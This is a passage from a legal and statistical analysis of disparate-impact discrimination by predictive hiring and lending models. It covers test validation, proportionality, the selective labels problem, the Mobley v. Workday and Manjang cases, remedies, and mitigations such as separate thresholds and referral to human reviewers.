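Courts have sometimes examined these studies closely. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had hired a psychologist shortly before the trial to validate its tests. The psychologist compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of workers and found significant correlations for only some groups of jobs. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by a better worker. The Guidelines also call for close review when a test has a low correlation and a large adverse impact. A correlation of 0.1 could therefore be enough for a test with a small disparity but not for one that excluded most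 Black applicants.

Even so, courts review the test, not its prediction about the individual. Douglas El, 55, drove disabled passengers for a SEPTA contractor until he lost his job because of a murder conviction from 40 years earlier, when he was 15. SEPTA's rules barred anyone who had ever been convicted of a violent crime. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), the same appeals court had doubts about the rule, but SEPTA's experts had testified that people with violent convictions remain more likely than others to commit violence even many years later. Mr El lost because he had no expert to contradict them. He needed evidence about people like him, not just his own 40 years without a violent conviction.

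### The 1978 definition of an unfair test

The Guidelines did address wrong predictions in section 14B(8). A test could be unfair if members of one race, sex or ethnic group characteristically scored lower than members of another, and the gap did not show up in a measure of job performance. An employer whose test had an adverse impact was generally supposed to investigate whether this was happening, if a study was technically feasible. In practice the duty fell on large employers and test publishers, because small firms have too few workers for a meaningful comparison.

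Suppose an employer's pass mark is 65, and minority workers who scored 60 do the job as well as majority workers who scored 70. The test understates minority workers' performance by ten points, so the employer rejects minority applicants who are as good as the majority applicants it hires. Section 14B(8) covered this error. It would also have covered Aaron Roth's SAT example if an employer had used the scores to choose workers, because the minority applicants with middling scores all turned out well.

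An employer that found such an error could revise or replace the test. The Guidelines also allowed the employer to change how it used the scores, so that a group's chance of being hired matched its chance of success. But since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex.

The definition did not cover mistakes that come with an accurate score. Suppose 40% of the people in each group who score 60 would do the job well. If 200 minority applicants and 50 majority applicants get that score and the employer rejects them all, it rejects 80 able minority applicants and 20 able majority applicants. The test is still fair by the 1978 definition, because a score of 60 predicts the same chance of success in both groups. The run would also be fair by that definition if the women who failed it were no more capable than the men who failed it.

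The definition also did not cover the hiring test that wrongly rejected 40% of the qualified applicants in Group B and 10% of those in Group A. The same share of each group got a high result, so neither group scored lower and there was no adverse impact to prompt an investigation.

Finally, the rule's reliability depended on the measure of performance. The Guidelines told employers to guard against biased ratings, which can hide bias in a test, but an employer with no other measure has nothing to check the ratings against.

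The agencies knew they were choosing one definition among several, and they called fairness in selection "a developing concept". In 1973 the psychologist Nancy Cole had proposed that capable applicants from every group should have the same chance of selection, which amounts to equal false negative rates. Under her definition, the hiring test and the run would both have been unfair. Many tests that treat equally promising people alike would also be unfair, for the reasons Grossman and colleagues give in their bail example.

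### Proportionality: weighing the harm to the people misjudged

An American employer that proves business necessity wins if the claimant has found no alternative, however many people the employer misjudged. EU and UK law add a further step. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian judges to ask whether the high meters were a suitable way to stop electricity theft and whether something less harmful would have worked equally well. Even if nothing else would have, they also had to decide whether the disadvantages were out of proportion to the aim.

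The Court also said that, in weighing the disadvantages, the judges had to consider that the company had raised the meters of everyone in the district, although most residents had apparently done nothing wrong. These residents were in effect the policy's false positives, so the Court's point matters for every group statistic.

UK courts apply a similar balancing test. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), a police legal adviser aged 62 could not reach the top pay grade without a law degree, which he did not have time to finish before he retired. The Supreme Court held that a tribunal must weigh the importance of the employer's aim against the effect on the disadvantaged group, and consider whether the employer could have made an exception for existing staff. Such an exception corrects a rule where it plainly gives the wrong result, without abolishing it. In *Hardys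 & Hansons v Lax* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that tribunals must judge the balance for themselves, and not just ask whether a reasonable employer might take the same view as the employer.

The weighing can change the result where a lender gains little from its refusals. Suppose the lender that loses €1,000 on a default and earns €100 on a good loan has 25 applicants with a 60% risk of default and another 25 with a 12% risk.

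| Risk of default | Losses avoided | Profit given up | Net gain from refusing | Reliable people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €15,000 | €1,000 | €14,000 | 10 |
| 12% | €3,000 | €2,200 | €800 | 22 |

If most of these applicants belong to an ethnic minority, the lender should have little trouble defending the first set of refusals. The second set would be harder to defend, because the lender turned away 22 reliable people to gain €800, which it could have covered by charging each of them about €37 more. In an American court, the lender could answer that a calibrated score and a profit-maximising cutoff serve a genuine business need, and the refusal of those 22 people would have no obvious relevance to that defence.

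European law could work this way, but there are few decisions on predictive models to confirm it. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man online credit based on a score. The score used his age, sex, native language and place of residence, and the lender had not looked at his income or payment record. The tribunal objected that the lender had judged him by how other people paid. But sex and language are protected grounds in Finland, so this was mainly a case of direct discrimination, and a lender whose model uses only financial data could argue that its case is different. European judges also accept that general rules are sometimes unavoidable. A lender with 100,000 applicants cannot interview them all, and interviews would also produce mistakes.

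### A duty to look for a better model

In the US, a claimant can still successfully challenge a valid test by finding a less discriminatory alternative. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that predictive models make such alternatives much easier to find because many models can be about equally accurate, which is known as predictive multiplicity. Some of those models will probably produce smaller disparities than others, and a company that looked only for accuracy would have had no reason to pick one of them.

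The lender with the 100 applicants might discover an alternative like this one, which makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants with a loan | 15 of 25 (60%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Majority applicants with a loan | 60 of 75 (80%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Reliable minority applicants refused | 4 of 18 (22%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
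| Reliable majority applicants refused | 6 of 62 (10%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |
| Loans that default | 5 | 5 |

Only the lender could have found this alternative, and it probably trained dozens of models anyway before choosing one. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models, both before and while they use a model. They think existing law can support this. A disparity that a company could have avoided at little cost is hard to call necessary, so the search could become part of the company's defence instead of the claimant's task.

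This idea had precedents. Under Section 3B of the Uniform Guidelines, employers were to investigate suitable alternatives as part of any validation study and, if several were substantially equally valid, choose the one with the least adverse impact. The UK Supreme Court remarked in *Essop* that a wise employer monitors its policies and tries to modify those that disadvantage a group.

The duty has limits even where a court accepts it. It is meant to reduce gaps in selection rates, so it would not help the qualified people in Group B. In the lender's case, the search reduces wrongful refusals of minority applicants, but the total across both groups stays at ten because two reliable majority applicants lose their loans. The law gives those two no claim to the old model. A company could also meet the duty by finding a model that approves more minority applicants who will default, which would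 narrow the gap in selection rates without helping any reliable minority applicants.

It is also hard to decide when two models are equally good. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas point out that a model that looks better on past data may not be better for new applicants. If a lender tries 500 models on the records of 1,000 people, a few will combine high accuracy with a small disparity by luck. They conclude that no formula can define the duty and that courts will have to ask what was reasonable. They also find that identifying the best alternative can be computationally infeasible, but that this is a weak excuse in practice because a company can often find a good one.

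Companies and outside reviewers may also disagree about how much accuracy is worth giving up. Under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the online lender Upstart let a law firm monitor its model from 2020 to 2024. The law firm looked for alternatives that would narrow the gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. When the monitoring ended, Upstart and the law firm still disagreed about whether a small loss of measured accuracy should rule out an alternative.

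### The federal government's new reading of business necessity

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the EEOC then planned to close almost all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

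The Office of Legal Counsel set out the legal argument in an opinion issued on 9 June 2026. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push private employers into doing so. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. An employer that fears a lawsuit over such a gap can protect itself by considering race in hiring, as New Haven did when it threw out its firefighters' exam. The Office concludes that Title VII is constitutional only if disparate impact serves to detect hidden intent. If an employer has a plausible reason for its test, intent becomes an unlikely explanation, so a plausible reason has to be enough to defend the test.

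That would make accuracy on average a very easy defence, since an employer would not have to worry much about whether a plausible screen predicts well. An employer could easily defend a model that correlates with performance at 0.1, and might not need a study at all. The opinion objects to the Guidelines' paperwork, which includes 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study. It also criticises EEOC advice that warned employers against criminal background checks that do not accurately "predict who will be a responsible, reliable, or safe employee".

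The opinion would also weaken any duty to search for alternatives. The claimant would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account, and if that is "reasonably debatable", the employer's assessment would prevail. When two models are tested on the same limited data, whether they are equally effective will nearly always be debatable.

The worry about quotas has some basis, since New Haven discarded a test because of the race of the people who passed. But an employer with a well-validated test already has a defence, and therefore little reason to use quotas. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. It lists aptitude tests and high school diplomas as presumptively job-related, but Duke Power lost that case for requiring them. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the company's segregated jobs, and a test introduced on the day Title VII took effect,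 made intentional discrimination a serious possibility. That may be true, but the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that the company had not intended to discriminate.

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have written a reply to the opinion, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII prohibits unjustified barriers and has never required racial proportionality. They say the opinion ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions and offers no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also stress that Congress wrote the standard into the statute.

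According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a group of former EEOC officials also points out that the opinion relies on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. They fear that the opinion will encourage employers to use AI screening tools without checking them against the job. One of them, the former chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Validation would at least reveal a tool that predicts nothing, but it might not explain the rejections, because a correlation shows that scores predict performance without showing why.

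### What has changed, and for whom

Kim and Johnson say that the opinion has no binding force outside the executive branch. In *The Death of Disparate Impact*, Epstein Becker Green says it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Other agencies have followed it anyway. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*), although federal agencies must still use job-related procedures.

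The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. The interpretive part contains the validation standards, including section 14B(8). The EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal of that part in November 2026, effective January 2027, and by October the proposal was under review at the White House. Withdrawing the record-keeping part requires a separate proposal and public comment. Without the records covered by that part, an employer may not know which groups its model rejects.

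Courts can still use the validation standards, because the standards never depended on the EEOC's power to make law. The EEOC (2026) notes that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The Guidelines had influence because judges found them persuasive, and National Law Review considers it an open question whether judges still will. Withdrawing the Guidelines also deprives employers of an official method for proving that a test is valid.

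In October the EEOC also dropped its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance had advised employers to consider how old and how serious an offence was, and to let applicants explain why a general rule should not apply to them. It was one of the few parts of federal disparate-impact policy that addressed people for whom a sound statistic gives the wrong prediction, and someone in Mr El's position could have cited it.

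Private claims continue under the old test. A worker has to complain to the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but Crowell & Moring expect the agency simply to issue the letter that allows the worker to go to court. The worker would then have to pay for statisticians the agency might have provided. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which is at issue in the case against the hiring-software company Workday.

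Disparate-impact claims are more secure in housing than in credit. The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulation on these claims, but tenants can still rely on the judgment. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, and borrowers have relied heavily on a federal regulation and its official commentary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to take disparate impact out of both. An American refused by a lender would therefore have a weaker claim than one rejected by an employer.

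States can enforce their own laws regardless of federal policy. California's employment regulations, for example, have expressly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) quotes economists who had seen fewer new clients ask for broad audits in recent years but still advise employers to collect the data in case of a lawsuit. National Law Review gives similar advice about validation records. A later administration could return to the old policy, and an employer that had discarded its validation studies would then struggle to prove that its model worked.

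## Proof and remedy: what a misjudged person can show and win

A rejected applicant needs the records that a careful company keeps in case of a lawsuit, but she usually can't see them. If the lender with the 100 applicants refuses a minority applicant who would have repaid, for example, all she has is a short email.

She may not even know that a model scored her. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the best-known American case, had to infer it partly from how quickly he was rejected, sometimes within hours. In another California lawsuit, applicants allege that Eightfold AI compiled reports on them without their knowledge (HR Dive, 2026). An American worker generally has 180 or 300 days to complain to the EEOC, so someone who learns about the model a year later may be too late.

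A rejected applicant also doesn't know how other applicants fared. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a woman of Russian origin for a software job without interviewing her, although it did not dispute that her experience matched the advertisement. The EU's Court of Justice held that the equality directives gave her no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. But if a company refuses to disclose anything, a court may count that among the facts that suggest discrimination. The Court had gone further in *Danfoss* (1989), a case about pay. It held that if nobody can understand how an employer sets wages, and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system isn't discriminatory. A rejected borrower could argue that an unexplained model is just as obscure, but she would still need figures showing that her group fares worse on average.

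Until 2014, British claimants could send the other side a statutory questionnaire, and a tribunal could hold evasive answers against it. Parliament abolished the procedure. Claimants in Britain and the United States can now get most of the data only after starting a claim, and an American claimant usually has to persuade a judge first that the claim is plausible. (Some rights to reasons come from other laws.)

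### What the lender's files leave out

Suppose a court orders the lender to hand over everything it has on the 100 applicants. The claimant would be able to fill in only part of the earlier table:

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | ? | ? | 25 |
| **Granted** | 5 | 70 | 75 |

The lender's files record only the mistakes that cost it money, the loans to people who defaulted. The lender looks very accurate because 93% of its borrowers repaid, but the files don't show how many of the 25 refused applicants would also have repaid. The share of reliable borrowers it turned away could be anywhere from zero, if all 25 would have defaulted, to 26% (25 of 95), if all 25 would have repaid. The all-knowing observer's figure was 12.5%, but no one could work that out from the files.

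Past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a student consultant for a small-loans company. If the model would have rejected an applicant the loan officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether that person had repaid, but if the model would have approved someone the officer had rejected, there was no loan to check.

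The files are even less informative about unequal errors. One of the 15 minority borrowers and four of the 60 majority borrowers defaulted, which is the same rate. Depending on which refused applicants would have repaid, the lender could have turned away anywhere from none to 42% of reliable minority applicants, and from none to 21% of reliable majority applicants. The true figures were 22% and 10%, but the files are equally consistent with a lender that wrongly refuses only majority applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that tests on approved borrowers misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for applicants as a whole. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selection rates don't have this problem.

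Real lenders can have far more unknown outcomes than this one. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, reports that the online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and made 53,367 loans. Of those borrowers, 8,644 defaulted and 44,723 did not. Nobody knows how many of the 337,277 people it refused would have repaid. If one in ten would have, LendingClub turned away 43% of its reliable applicants, and if half would have, it turned away 79%.

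The claimant could point to the lender's own scores, which gave each of the 25 refused applicants a 60% chance of default. The lender therefore presumably expected ten of them to repay. That is useful evidence about the group, but it doesn't identify the ten. The lender also can't check the 60%, because it has never lent to anyone with that score under its current policy, so a mistaken score can go uncorrected for years. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) describes how a bank that is reluctant to lend to minority borrowers never learns their true risk, which leaves those borrowers with more expensive lenders.

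### Learning from lenient officers and random loans

Differences between decision-makers can fill some of the gaps. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to a strict loan officer and 1,000 to a lenient one.

| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Lenient officer | 800 | 90 | 710 |

Random assignment makes the two sets of applicants similar, so at least 710 of the strict officer's applicants must have been reliable too, give or take chance variation. She approved only 570 reliable people, so she refused at least 140. Based on her own records alone, her false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 41%. Adding her colleague's records narrows the range to between 20% and 37%. The range remains this wide because nobody knows how many of the 200 people the lenient officer refused were reliable.

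*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that used differences between strict and lenient judges in a similar way. D'Amour explains how a trial comparing two groups of human decision-makers can also narrow the range for a model that has never made a real decision. But a lender that replaces all its officers with one model and one threshold loses this source of evidence.

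Another approach is to assume that refused applicants are not too different from accepted ones with similar files. Suppose half of the accepted borrowers with a certain kind of file default, and the lender refuses 90 people with the same kind. If the refused applicants' odds of default are between half and twice those of the accepted borrowers, between 30 and 60 of the 90 would have repaid. Mansouri uses limits of this kind to calculate how bad a model's largest errors could be. But the claimant can't prove the limit from the lender's records, so her expert might choose a factor of two and the lender's expert a factor of five. The method also requires some accepted applicants with comparable files, and the lender with the 100 applicants accepted no one above its threshold.

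Lenders often guess whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. In the simplest version, they train a model on accepted borrowers and apply it to the refused applicants. If the model underrates some of those applicants, the guesses will contain the same error.

The best evidence comes from lending to some people the model would refuse. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from a lender that had approved a random sample of applicants. They found that guessing the outcomes of refused applicants improved scoring models only modestly, and that testing such methods on previously accepted customers gave misleading results. A better way of estimating a model's accuracy helped more. Using it to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

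Random loans are expensive, though. Suppose a lender has refused 2,000 people, then lends to 100 of them at random, and 40 repay. It can then estimate that 30% to 50% of the 2,000, or 600 to 1,000 people, were reliable. At a loss of €1,000 per default and a profit of €100 per good loan, the experiment costs €56,000, and it leaves 60 people with debts they can't repay. A claimant can't make the lender run it before she brings her claim.

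Other records sometimes show how a rejected applicant would probably have behaved. Blattner and Nelson judged refused mortgage applicants by how they handled their other debts, and a claimant's expert could try the same if a court gave access to credit records. Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes to test which missing outcomes are most worth recovering. Recovering the most informative 16% removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors at a given threshold, compared with 16% when the same share was chosen at random.

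### Missing data on ethnicity

A claimant knows her own ethnicity but not that of the other loan applicants, and the lender may not know theirs either. A US federal rule generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, except for mortgages. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive and allows companies to process it only under exceptions, such as explicit consent. These rules make it harder to discriminate deliberately, but also harder to calculate the selection rates that a claim of indirect discrimination usually needs.

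Researchers can estimate race from names and neighbourhoods, as in the study of tax audits. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) did this for 125,345 people who applied to an online lender for a three-year loan. It treated each estimate as a probability, then repeated the analysis with each person assigned to their most likely group.

Mistakes in such estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose the true selection rates are 60% for the minority and 80% for the majority. If 30% of the people whom an expert labels as minority actually belong to the majority, and 10% of those labelled as majority belong to the minority, the measured rates will be about 66% and 78%. The ratio rises from 75% to 85%, which is above the four-fifths mark. Mistakes can also exaggerate a disparity, as when the method mostly identifies minority applicants who live in poor districts and the lender refuses such people more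 often. In both cases, the defendant's expert can challenge the estimate.

### The argument that algorithms make proof easier

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more optimistic. They point out that human decisions are hard to examine, because a manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why he preferred one candidate. Nobody can rerun his decision with one fact changed, but an expert can do this with an algorithm. If a CV, like Mobley's, mentions Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta, the expert can delete the name and see whether the score changes.

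The expert can also examine how people built the model. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores applicants from the one that learns the scoring rule from data. Somebody has to specify which outcome the learning program should predict and which facts it may use. A disparity may come from the chosen outcome, the available facts, a failure to use them well, or real differences between groups, and an expert can test for each. For example, an expert could discover that the hospital algorithm predicted costs instead of illness, whereas a doctor who gave less care to patients with lower costs might never have said so.

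This argument is convincing about discrimination, provided that claimants can get the training data and the model. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the benefits depend on rules requiring companies to keep both and make them available. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Rerunning a lender's model is less helpful for proving that a prediction was wrong. An expert can find out why a borrower was refused and what would have changed the result, but not whether she would have repaid. This is known as the "selective labels" problem, because repayment is observed only for people who receive loans.

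### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If Mobley had an average chance each time, and the decisions were independent, the probability of 100 rejections would be less than one in 2,000. But applicants differ widely, and the same CV goes to every employer, so the rejections alone can't show whether the software, the employers or Mobley's qualifications caused them.

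The plaintiffs argue that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing staff and reproduce old biases. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications and its customers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated part of their hiring to its software.

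Plaintiffs don't have to prove an individual error to establish disparate impact. Workday objected that the plaintiffs were not qualified for every job they applied for. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin answered that being qualified is not an element of a disparate impact claim. To seek an injunction, applicants only need to show that the software denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't need to show that they would have got the job. Their qualifications could matter later, when the court considers damages.

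The order let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Applicants could join only if Workday's AI had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them and they had not received a recommendation. One of the tools compares a CV with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low", and a "low" rating could count as not receiving a recommendation. Workday said it does not predict how well anyone will do in a job. If that is right, it is unclear what would make a "low" rating wrong, other than a misreading of the CV.

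In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for six more months to prepare their class action motion, saying Workday had produced data late or incompletely, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). On 6 March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, not only employees, from disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts had ruled otherwise. HR Dive reports that she also dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them.

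On 22 June, Lin let the amended Californian claims proceed because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters in California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let the disability claim proceed, which alleges that the software treats things like medical leave as signs of illness. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026)).

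The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for permission to sue as a class. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software has a disparate impact on anyone.

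The comparison between employers is a fair reason not to rely on the plaintiffs' own stories, but most applications to any employer fail, so it is weak evidence about whether the software makes rejection more likely for older people. Evidence about scores is missing partly because applicants don't have the records. In 2025 Workday told the court that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's rating, but applicants can do neither themselves. The court had also suggested using graduation years to estimate age. After nearly four years, the plaintiffs are still arguing about facts that Kleinberg and colleagues would want companies to store and disclose from the start.

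### A courier who could prove the mistake

Pa Edrissa Manjang had less trouble showing that a computer was wrong about him. Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in England in 2019. The company asked couriers for selfies through its app and used face verification software to check that they were the account holders. In 2021 he lost access to the app after a failed check, and the company told him of "continued mismatches" between his photographs. If the photographs were all of him, the mismatches were false negatives, and he lost work because of each one.

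In *Manjang v Uber Eats*, anyone could have established Manjang's identity by looking at him and his documents, so selective labels were not a problem. But to claim indirect discrimination, he also had to show that the identity checks put Black couriers at a particular disadvantage. A white courier whose checks failed because of a cracked camera would have lost the same income but would not have had this claim.

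The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and a couriers' union helped to fund the case. The Commission was concerned that nobody had told Manjang that his account was being closed or given him an effective way to challenge the technology. Uber tried and failed to have the claim struck out. It denied that the automated check was the reason he had temporarily lost access, and said that human reviewers were involved. In March 2024, before the final hearing, the parties settled for an undisclosed sum, so no tribunal decided how often the software failed for Black couriers, or how large a difference in failure rates would have been enough to support his claim. The Dutch student who complained about her exam software lost her case after a full decision.

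### Who benefits when a claim succeeds

Suppose the minority applicants win their case against the lender. The table shows everyone it refused.

| Refused applicants | Model was right | Model was wrong | Share in the group claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Majority | 9 | 6 | Generally no |

The model was right about six of the ten people who can share in the claim. Of the ten people it misjudged, six can't.

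An injunction might still help those six. When Duke Power lost *Griggs*, it had to stop using the diploma rule against Black workers, and if it dropped the rule altogether, white men without diplomas, about two-thirds of white men in North Carolina, benefited too. But the lender could also comply by adopting a model that moves some mistakes from the minority to the majority, like the alternative that refused eight reliable majority applicants instead of six.

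Individual errors matter more when a court awards money. When a group wins a hiring claim in the United States, the court generally presumes that each rejected member lost out because of the practice, unless the employer proves that it would have rejected that person anyway. If there were fewer jobs than claimants, the court may divide the lost pay among them. Suppose the employer wrongly excluded ten people from competing for two jobs, each worth $50,000 in lost pay. Each person would get $10,000, including those who would have been poor workers, and the best candidate would recover a fifth of what the job would have paid her. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed compensation for harms such as distress, but only in cases of intentional discrimination, so a disparate impact claimant can't make up the difference that way.

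European law also provides compensation for some people whom the employer was right to reject. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a case of direct sex discrimination, the Court of Justice let Germany cap an applicant's compensation at three months' salary if the employer proved that a better candidate would have got the job anyway. The cap could not apply to an applicant who would have got the job without the discrimination. British tribunals multiply lost earnings by the claimant's chance of getting the job, so a 30% chance of a job worth £40,000 comes to £12,000. If indirect discrimination was unintentional, they must consider other remedies before awarding any money.

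A law that required proof of an individual error would protect almost nobody, because a refused borrower can't show that she would have repaid a loan she never received. The presumptions about lost pay make the employer bear that uncertainty, since it chose the test and has the records. But they only help people who can first show that the practice disadvantaged a protected group, so the six reliable majority applicants face the same uncertainty without any presumption in their favour.

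## Reducing unequal errors, and the legal limits on using protected traits

A refused borrower can rarely prove that she would have repaid, so a correct prediction would help her more than a legal claim afterwards. Developers can make a model's mistakes rarer or spread them more evenly across groups. But some methods require giving the model each applicant's ethnicity or sex, and discrimination law also protects majority applicants.

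### Buying more information

The lender that loses €1,000 on a default and earns €100 on a good loan can accept a default risk of at most about 9%. Suppose 100 minority applicants have little credit history, and the model gives each a 12% risk. The lender refuses them all, although 88 would have repaid. It could lower its threshold for this group and lend to everyone. Or it could buy their rent payment records, which might show that 60 have a 5% risk and the other 40 a 22.5% risk.

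| | Refuse all 100 | Lower the threshold | Buy rent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable people with a loan | 0 | 88 | 57 |
| Defaulters with a loan | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Lender's result | €0 | −€3,200 | +€2,700, minus the cost of the records |

The lender gains if the records cost less than €27 per applicant, but the 31 reliable people whose rent records look bad still get no loan.

Reich calls this approach "affirmative information". Using her survey data on rent and utility payments, she compared it with affirmative action, which favours a disadvantaged group to offset its disadvantage. To test affirmative information, she added facts about the less-educated group, such as food security, family structure and use of social programmes. This reduced the average squared error for that group only slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092. To test affirmative action, she lowered that group's cutoff until its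 reliable members were approved as often as reliable members of the more-educated group.

Lowering the cutoff initially helped reliable less-educated people more. But a lender forced to accept extra defaults will probably become stricter with everyone. When Reich simulated this response, affirmative action helped the less-educated group modestly and reduced approvals of reliable people in the other group. Better information left the other group's approvals almost unchanged, and it helped the less-educated group more than affirmative action did, except where lending was very lenient. The simulation left out the cost of collecting the data.

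More information can also hurt a group. If the lender had accepted risks of up to 15%, it would have lent to all 100 applicants without the rent records. Using the records would have led it to refuse 40 of them, including 31 reliable people. Questions about food and family are intrusive, and if a lender asked only minority applicants these questions, those applicants could complain of worse treatment. It would be safer to invite anyone with little credit history to supply more evidence.

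### Separate models and separate thresholds

If the same fact means different things in different groups, a developer can train a separate model for each group. In Aaron Roth's SAT example, this would prevent all 40 wrongful refusals of minority applicants, and no majority applicant would lose a loan. If the number of loans or jobs is fixed, however, accepting those 40 would mean rejecting other applicants. The lender also needs to know every applicant's ethnicity and have enough records on each group. Separate models achieve little where the patterns are similar across groups, as Blattner and Nelson found with American mortgages.

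A separate threshold for minority applicants changes the decision but not the prediction. Every minority applicant whose risk falls between the old cutoff and the new one gets a loan, including those who will default. The lender bears the losses, and it still refuses a majority applicant with a 12% risk while lending to a minority applicant with the same risk.

The two remedies can be hard to tell apart. In the SAT example, using separate models has the same effect as setting a cutoff of 1,000 for the minority and 1,200 for the majority. These cutoffs differ in SAT points but correspond to the same chance of repayment.

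### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A lender can also ask a loan officer to decide when the model is unsure. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to do this. With selective abstention, the officer does not see an uncertain prediction and has to decide without it. With selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag as a warning. In both cases, the program measures uncertainty by entropy:

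H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of default. Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and falls to 0 when the model is certain. Suppose the lender with the 100 applicants refers everyone with an entropy above 0.9. The scores of 4% and 12% have entropies of 0.24 and 0.53, so it refers only the 25 people with a score of 60%, whose entropy is 0.97. They include 40% of the minority applicants and 20% of the majority applicants, although the same rule applies to everyone.

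Whether a referral harms these applicants depends on the officer. The model would have refused all 25, so the ten reliable ones could benefit. But if the officer approves ten of the 25 at random, about four will repay and six will default. Sargeant and colleagues cite a study of American bail judges in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. This is only indirect evidence about loan officers. A few of the judges did beat the algorithm, but nobody knows how to identify such people in advance.

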